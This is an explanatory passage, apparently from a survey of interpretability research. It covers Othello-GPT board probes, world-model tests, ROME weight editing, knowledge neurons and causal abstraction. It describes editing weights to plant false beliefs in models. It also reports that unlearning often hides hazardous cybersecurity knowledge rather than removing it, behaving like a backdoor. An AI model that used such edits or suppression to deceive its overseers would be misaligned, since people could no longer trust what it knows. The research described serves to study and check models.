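Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network represents the board linearly, relative to the player about to move. They trained linear probes to label each disc as belonging to that player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes that labeled discs black or white. Li and colleagues had used black and white labels on the same network and concluded that its representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

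The reason is simple arithmetic. Let s be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

colour = s × t,

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can't multiply s by t, even if the network encodes both perfectly. A score of 75% is roughly what a probe would get by recognising the empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication. The worry about the original probes was therefore partly right, since they seem to have worked out the colours from a board that the network encodes in other terms.

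With linear directions, steering alone is enough to edit the board. At each layer, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square. Flipping discs this way reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the older method's 0.12. Some attention heads attend only to the player's own moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" labels well.

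They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it for one such disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network seems to use this information too, though less cleanly.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the sensible labels because the rules are the same for both players. But a researcher who had used linear probes only to look for black and white pieces would have concluded that the network had no usable representation of the board. A probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong concept.

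Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Directions found with a probe for the classic game could be used to edit the encoded board in a variant about as well as the variant's own directions, even where the two sets were only moderately similar. This is some evidence that a network reuses its encoding of the board, though only across closely related versions of the game.

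### One model of the game, or many local rules?

If Othello-GPT computed the state of the board and then used it to find the legal moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the legal moves were often correct first. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut based on which squares are empty could find many of them. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the moves it predicted in these positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a shortcut.

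*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes a network that computes the board from many rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule is roughly "if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably the opponent's". The rule is often wrong, and later layers correct its errors.

The network also seems to choose moves using local rules. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make some move legal. In layers 4 to 6, the team found neurons that detect 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Each neuron covers patterns for one square. Other neurons respond mostly to the number of moves played so far, which helps because corners are rarely legal early on. Ablating a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, so no single rule matters much. The team's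 best guess was that the network has no short general algorithm for finding legal moves, but they couldn't rule one out.

Readers of the report replied that any algorithm may look like this inside a transformer. A program that checks for legal moves with a loop also runs as a long series of local checks, and if all the checks run at once, the loop is no longer visible. Another reader pointed out that a transformer can't update the board move by move as a person would. It finishes computing the boards after moves 20 and 21 at the same layer, so it can't use the first to compute the second. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, the network has to work from partial guesses.

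The heuristics account has one advantage in that it could explain the network's rare illegal moves. Several rules that are only usually right may fail together on unusual boards.

The edits still show that the network computes a representation of the board from the list of moves and uses it to choose the next move. Under the heuristics account, the network also uses this representation, but computes it with many local rules instead of one compact rule that applies everywhere.

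### Good predictions from a bad map

Other researchers have tested for a model of the world without looking inside the network. The usual test is whether each predicted move is legal, but Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that this test is weak. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 high, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

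"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same position. The distinction test checks whether it tells two different positions apart by finding the continuations that are legal in only one of them. The paper applies both tests to transformers trained on taxi directions in Manhattan and to the two versions of Othello-GPT. It also adds detours, replacing some of a network's choices with random legal ones.

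| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid sequences with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Without detours, the shortest-route network gave valid directions 99% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from its activations with 91% accuracy. But its map was so poor that a few detours made most of its routes fail. Even the random-walk network's routes implied a map of Manhattan with physically impossible streets. Occasional errors don't explain those streets, because routes from the true map, with errors added at the same rate, produced a much more sensible map.

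The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passes the outside tests nearly perfectly. Nanda and colleagues edited this version, and the results of their edits agree with those tests. The version trained on championship games shows that how often a network plays legal moves in ordinary games is a poor guide to how it plays after an unusual move.

### Using the model for something else

A network might track the board for the task it was trained on but not use the board for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by taking trained networks and training them a little further on new tasks. For Othello, they assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on 100 examples. They then checked whether it gave the same label to identical boards reached by different move orders, and different labels to different boards.

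A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, while an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained network was worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that such networks recover only enough of the board to determine the next move.

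The paper's own appendix complicates this criticism. Earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy at predicting which colour has more discs from 75% to 96%. Random labels are a hard test for a network that encodes the board square by square, because boards that differ in one square have nearly the same encoding. But that doesn't explain why identical boards got different labels, so the criticism still has some force.

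In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The search found Newton's law every time when they applied it to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

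Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned the distances between bins only roughly, so it could hardly learn a law about them. Liu and colleagues gave the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training to stop errors from building up.

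What their networks encoded then depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The network that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, predicted orbits more accurately. So a network can fail a test for Newton's concepts because it encodes Kepler's, much as Othello-GPT seemed to lack a linear board until researchers probed for "mine" and "yours".

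But Liu and colleagues only used probes, so they showed that force can be decoded from the network, not that the network uses it. Force might be decodable even if the network never calculates it. Over short time steps, the force on a planet is roughly proportional to its next position, minus twice its current position, plus its previous one. A network that holds the current and previous positions and predicts the next will therefore contain something close to the force.

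### Chess

The evidence from chess, which has more complicated rules, is less favourable. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games. Those with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. The networks then played an opponent that always moves legally but picks the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. It provoked an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. It did so in just under 40% of games against a network trained on 16 million human games, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

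A network can have an accurate board and still apply the rules badly, so Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that picks moves to confuse a board probe. This opponent led the random-game network to make an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent playing at random. The illegal moves were usually illegal on the probe's board as well, so errors in that board did not explain them. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board a probe finds plays no causal role in choosing moves.

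That claim seems too strong. Their probes read the last layer, where a network may no longer be using the board, and label pieces as White's or Black's, the kind of label that misled researchers in Othello. They also never edited an encoded board to see whether the network's moves changed.

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, provides better evidence that a chess network can do more than apply local rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela represents the best moves for later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of the current move depends heavily on those representations. Leela receives the board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves.

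## Changing a stored fact by editing weights

Othello-GPT works out a new board for each game, so researchers test whether it uses the board by changing its activations. But a fact such as the Space Needle's location is the same in every text. When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it has to get the city from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find the weights that GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, uses to recall such facts. They then changed those weights to give the model a false belief, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris.

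A fact can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object and should leave unrelated facts unchanged.

### Finding where the fact appears

Their method for locating a fact, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
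3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored activation, at one token position and one layer, and let the later layers respond.

The effect of that activation is

P(Seattle, noisy run with the activation restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run).

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Meng and colleagues measured an average fall of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected where the model is about to give its answer, but the effect at the subject's name, earlier in the prompt, was a new finding.

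At that early site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then restored activations at the subject's last token again, but held the MLPs there at their noisy values. Restoring activations from the lowest layers now had no effect, so those activations must affect the output through later MLPs. Holding the attention layers at their noisy values instead did not remove the effect.

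Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer MLPs receive a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has learned about it. In their account, attention in later layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

The location is approximate because researchers usually restore the MLP outputs of 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together. Adding noise is also a crude way to corrupt a prompt, as Zhang and Nanda found in the name task.

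### Rewriting one matrix

An MLP contains two matrices. The first produces a list of neuron activations, and the second, W, turns that list into the MLP's output. Meng and colleagues call the list a key, k, and the output a value, v, so Wk = v. On their account, the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that includes "Seattle".

To change the fact, they look for a new matrix Ŵ that returns a chosen value v\* for the subject's key k\*, while changing the values of other keys as little as possible. If the columns of K are existing keys and the columns of V are their values, the problem is to minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. The solution is

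Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k\* is the subject's key. Meng and colleagues record the neuron activations at the last token of its name and average them over 50 random lead-in texts.
- v\* is the new value. An optimiser searches for an output that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's own output. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
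- C = KKᵀ summarises which neurons other text activates, and in what combinations. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia.
- Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that the edited matrix returns exactly v\*.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. The method is therefore called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the rank-one pattern is distinctive enough that it can help reveal which layer someone has edited.

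Suppose an MLP has two neurons and outputs two numbers, the first for "Seattle" and the second for "Paris". W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first neuron adds only to "Seattle" and the second only to "Paris". C is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The Space Needle activates only the first neuron, with k\* = (2, 0), so the old value is Wk\* = (2, 0). The new value should be v\* = (0, 2).

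1. The difference v\* − Wk\* is (−2, 2).
2. The divisor k\*ᵀk\* is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, so Λ = (−0.5, 0.5).
3. The update Λk\*ᵀ has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
4. Adding it to W gives Ŵ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edited matrix turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), as intended. The Eiffel Tower, with key (0, 2), still gives (0, 2), because its key has no overlap with k\*. But suppose Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (2, 1). Its value was (2, 1), which favoured "Seattle", and is now (0, 3), which favours "Paris". The edit changed what the first neuron adds to the output, so it affects every subject that activates that neuron.

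The matrix C is meant to limit this damage. If k\* is (2, 2) and the second neuron is much more active than the first on other text, C might have rows (1, 0) and (0, 4). Then C⁻¹k\* = (2, 0.5), and the edit changes the first neuron's output weights four times as much as the second's.

### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact test set, which has 21,919 false statements that contradict what the model would normally output. After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one, both on the original prompt and on paraphrases. They also checked similar subjects, for which the old object should still be more probable. The table gives the percentage of successes for GPT-2 XL.

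| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing selected "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method except ROME either failed on many paraphrases or changed the model's answers about many similar subjects. The contrast was sharper in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, where ordinary further training left 10.3% of the prompts about similar subjects correct, compared with 78.9% for ROME.

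An edit could also affect what the model wrote when it wasn't asked about the fact directly. After an edit that made medicine the field of the physicist Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers judged the texts written after ROME edits more consistent with the inserted facts than those written after edits by the limited-training method, but somewhat less fluent.

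### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and results on paraphrases were best at the 18th layer. Causal tracing had pointed to the same region, and they took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

Both sets of results were averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two methods also agree about individual facts. If tracing finds one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better for the first. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited it at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise.

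At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited, yet edits within that range still changed those facts.

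The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The last layer's failures probably account for most of the variation, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got much the same result with paraphrases and similar subjects, with another dataset, and with GPT-2 XL. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left far more to predict, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

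The link was clearest in a task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the model was trained to give the correct answer despite noise added to the subject. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% of the variation, and it was better to ignore the tracing results and edit an early-to-middle layer.

They suggest that an edit can work where the fact isn't stored because information accumulates in the residual stream from layer to layer, so a strong enough signal from one layer can override what several others add. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which fits the original conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. But if that conjecture is right, a successful edit at layer 6 can't show that the old fact was stored there.

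ROME's algebra leads to the same conclusion. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and explains that any linear transformation can be treated as a memory that maps keys to values. The formula guarantees that Ŵk\* = v\* whatever W contained before, and an optimiser has already chosen v\* to produce the new answer. So the edit will work if the matrix's output can influence the answer strongly enough, whether or not the matrix held the old fact.

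In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with truthful question answering. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding the standard steering directions at those heads made answers more truthful, while doing so at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

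They then used an optimiser to find the best edit for each set of heads. The selected heads now did about as well as the same training applied to all the heads, but in many cases so did 16 random heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked just as well on their own, although a probe could read little about truthfulness from any of them. The selected heads seem to have done better earlier because the standard steering directions were weak at the other heads. Truthfulness is a general tendency and might be easier to influence from many places than one fact about the Space Needle. Still, the experiment shows why researchers should compare an edit with equally well optimised edits elsewhere.

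Causal tracing is still useful. Hase and colleagues think it answers the separate question of where activations carry information about the fact, and they credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token. But restoring an activation in a noisy run shows only that it is sufficient to bring back the answer, not which weights put the information there. Later editing methods, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, make similar assumptions about how models store facts, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). These methods could work well even if those assumptions were wrong.

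### Facts or habits of wording?

Before ROME, Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed that a model stores each fact in a few "knowledge neurons", typically two to five. They ranked neurons by how strongly the probability of the right answer depended on them, switched off the top few, and found that the answer became less likely. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that neither this method nor ROME locates knowledge.

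They first used Dai and colleagues' procedure to look for grammar instead of facts. In phrases such as "those horses", BERT has to match the first word to a singular or plural noun. The procedure found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. It found the plural neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Switching off the plural neuron also made words such as "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those".

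By the standard used for facts, BERT therefore stores grammatical number in two neurons. But switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" is correct with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule. The neurons they found also don't determine BERT's choices by themselves, since editing them overturned at most 5.2% of those choices. They cite tests in which such edits to facts succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time.

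ROME is much more reliable on the edited prompt, but in the examples that Niu and colleagues give, its effects can be oddly narrow:

- After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the capital of Canada was Rome. The model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada, and "Rome is the capital of" with Italy.
- After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache. For "tooth pain" it still recommended a dentist.
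- An edit that made "the authors" take "is" instead of "are" had no effect on "the pilots".

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", which determine what words come next, and that these patterns should not be called knowledge. The grammar result seems to me the weaker part of their case.

Because ROME's formula applies to any matrix, its ability to alter both grammar and facts is unsurprising and provides little evidence about how the model represents either.

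The failure with "tooth pain" is more informative, and the two-neuron example suggests why. A ROME edit changes the output for keys that overlap with k\*. If "tooth pain" activates mostly different neurons from "toothache", the edit will not change the output for "tooth pain", for the same reason that it did not change the output for the unrelated Eiffel Tower.

The Canadian example has a milder explanation. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so changing it in both takes two edits. A network might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and use both. That would be fragmented knowledge, but more than a habit of wording. Pierre Curie's invented vaccine also counts against the narrowest reading, because the edit affected more than the words in the prompt.

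### What should follow from a new fact

If a model uses a stored fact as a step in reasoning, changing the fact should also change whatever follows from it. Yao and colleagues (2023), cited by Niu and colleagues, tested this. In one example, an edit changes the university of the computer scientist Watts Humphrey from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods succeeded on about 90% of paraphrases but only about 50% of such implications.

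In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a larger test, RippleEdits, with about 5,000 edits. They use one example, an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe as a brother of the musician Prince, to illustrate all six of their criteria.

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is Carminowe's sibling |
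| Composition through the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Composition through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same as before |

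Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the six criteria. They did better on larger models, while edits to facts about well-known subjects led to more logical errors. MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues released the same year, focuses on whether edited models can answer questions that take several steps.

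Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results on RippleEdits. This still left a lot of room for improvement, but the models drew more of the consequences than when an editor wrote the fact into an MLP, which suggests that their failures weren't only failures of reasoning. One likely reason for the difference is that ROME's edit takes effect when the subject's key reaches the edited layer. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince. If the model works out who the founder is only after that layer, the edit can't supply the new brother.

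RippleEdits is still in use, but its scores need careful interpretation because researchers calculate them only for edits that pass an initial check. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed, depending on the model and method. A method that succeeds on only the 18 easiest edits could therefore appear to handle their consequences better than one that succeeds on 99. The paper finds that models that fill in masked words handle ripple effects at least about as well as two ordinary language models, which write from left to right. It also tests a correction for edits whose answers are several tokens long, but draws no strong conclusion about whether this helps with related facts, because the correction changes which edits pass the check.

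### Several routes to a fact

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, gives a more detailed account of how a model recalls a fact. Shone and Dunlap argue more broadly that single neurons are easier to interpret than many researchers assumed. They examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output, then tested their account by switching neurons off. They found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, so researchers usually have to change many neurons to make it get the fact wrong. The neurons on these paths generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model arrives at it.

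This is evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in two to five neurons, and it helps explain why knowledge-neuron edits so often fail. It also makes the results of Hase and colleagues less puzzling. An edit at one layer can install a new answer just by outweighing the signals from the other paths, but a researcher who wanted to remove the old answer would have to deal with every path.

The findings are mixed on whether these neurons hold knowledge or habits of wording. Niu and colleagues' account would not lead one to expect neurons for concepts related to a fact. Yet one of Shone and Dunlap's own examples fits that account rather well. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John the Evangelist, which have only the name in common.

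The difference between outweighing a fact and removing it matters in practice for "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of publicly available models trained to forget hazardous text about cybersecurity with those of the original models. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the forgetting extended to new questions, it seemed to work like a backdoor, a trained response that a particular kind of input triggers.

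A low score on questions about the forgotten topic can't show whether a model has lost the answer or is suppressing it, because the model fails the test either way. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar problem in a controlled study, where models seemed to have forgotten information when given standard tests, but not when given changed questions and strategic prompts.

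## Matching a network to an algorithm, and why any network can be matched

Experiments like flipping an Othello disc or moving the Space Needle to Paris each test one piece of information. Researchers also make larger claims, such as that a network solves a task by the same steps as a particular algorithm. The main framework for testing such claims is causal abstraction. A researcher writes down the algorithm and decides which activations stand for each of its steps. The researcher then changes the same step in both the algorithm and the network and checks whether their answers match.

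Much of this work uses a small puzzle called the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, that is, if (a = b) = (c = d). So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, A, B, C) is False. Psychologists have long used versions of the task to test whether animals and small children can compare relations as well as objects. One obvious algorithm has two intermediate steps:

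P = (a = b)
Q = (c = d)
answer = (P = Q)

A network that always answers correctly may compute P and Q, or it may do something else entirely.

### Swapping one step

For the base input (A, A, B, C), P is True and Q is False, so the answer is False. For the source input (D, E, F, F), P is False and Q is True, so the answer is again False. Replacing the base's P with the source's P, while keeping the base's Q, makes P and Q both False, so they are equal and the answer becomes True.

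An interchange intervention makes this swap in both the algorithm and the network. If a researcher has found the activations that stand for P, copying them from the source run into the base run should make the network answer True, even though it answers False to each input alone. Because the source's answer was False, the copy can't have produced True just by carrying that answer over.

One swap isn't enough to tell what the copied activations encode, because the network would also answer True if they encoded Q or the identity of the first object. The table shows the answer the network should give for the base (A, A, B, C) after copies from three sources, depending on what the copied activations encode.

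| Source | a = b | c = d | First object | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (D, E, F, F) | True | True | True | False |
| (D, E, F, G) | True | False | True | True |
| (D, D, F, F) | False | True | True | True |

No two columns are the same, so three swaps are enough to tell these four possibilities apart. In practice, researchers run thousands of swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. When True and False are equally common, a useless match scores about 50%.

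The general condition is

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i).

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the activations into a change to those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

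An alignment map translates between the network and the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines it as a way of sorting the network's variables into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for those that correspond to nothing in it. Each of the algorithm's variables also gets a function that turns the activations in its group into a value, such as True or False. Whether the network matches the algorithm depends heavily on the choice of map.

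### Searching for the right activations

In an early application, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to judge the logical relation between pairs of English sentences. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program that uses natural logic generated the sentences. Natural logic compares matching words first, then the phrases that contain them, and finally the whole sentences. On a hard test set, a BERT model was right 88.5% of the time and an LSTM, an older type of network, 46.3%.

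Geiger and colleagues swapped activations that might represent the intermediate comparisons, such as the relation between the two object phrases. They concluded that BERT had partly reproduced the structure of the natural-logic program and that the LSTM had not. The LSTM is a useful but undemanding comparison because it hadn't learned the task.

That method copies whole groups of neurons, so it can only find a variable that has neurons to itself. A network with two neurons shows how it can miss a perfect match. The example comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The network checks whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its neurons mix the inputs:

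h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The neurons (h₁, h₂) are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source (1, 1). Taking the first input from the source should make both inputs true. But copying the first neuron from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs False.

However, the mixing is a rotation by 20 degrees. After rotating the activations back, the coordinates are the inputs themselves, (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base now gives (1, 1). Reapplying the 20-degree rotation turns this into (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88, and the network outputs True. The network treats the two inputs as separate variables, but neither variable has its own neuron.

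In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates k that will stand for each variable.
2. Run the base and source inputs, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
3. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
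4. Undo the rotation, put the result back into the base run, and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Adjust R to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights fixed, and repeat with new swaps.

With k = 1, step 3 amounts to patching along a single direction, as in the dispute about GPT-2's MLP layer.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that has three layers of 16 neurons and solves the equality task perfectly. The table gives interchange-intervention accuracy in per cent. In the first three rows, each variable has eight coordinates.

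| Intermediate steps in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b and c = d | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| a = b only | 90 | 56 | 50 |
| Identity of the first object | 52 | 53 | 51 |
| a = b and c = d, searching whole neurons only | 60 | 56 | 52 |

The first layer matches the obvious algorithm perfectly, but only after a rotation. The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to learn the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

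A high score for a relation might just mean that the copied coordinates contain both objects, since copying a and b also copies whether they are equal. Geiger and colleagues therefore learned a second rotation to look for the first object inside the coordinates that stood for a = b. This second rotation scored 51%, so the network seems to have encoded equality itself.

The same check gave the opposite result for a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". A variable for whether the first word implies the second scored 100% on swaps. But the second rotation split that variable's coordinates into one part for each word, with an accuracy of 98%. The coordinates encoded the two words, and later layers apparently computed the relation between them. So even a perfect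 score on swaps can give the wrong idea of which concept a network encodes.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the search to a language model not trained specifically for the task. They used Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA that follows instructions. They asked it to say yes only if an item's price was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Their version of the search also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

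Alpaca was right about 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that would all solve the task:

| Intermediate steps in the algorithm | Best accuracy after swaps | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | At least 85% | About 50% |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | At least 85% | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | About 72% | About 60% |
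| The pair of limits, as one item | About 72% | About 60% |

They concluded that Alpaca checks the price against each limit, and found that the match held up when they varied the inputs and instructions. The top two rows don't conflict, because the first algorithm is a less detailed version of the second. The bottom two are clearly worse, though still above their baselines. But the rotation matrix alone contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so the search may have produced some of the match by itself.

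### A match for every network

In their 2023 work on the equality task, Geiger and colleagues tested this by running the search on untrained networks, which had random weights and answered no better than chance. The score stayed near 50% in small networks. It rose when the hidden layers were far larger than the input, because the search could then draw on many more random structures.

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof relies on a few assumptions, two of which are central.

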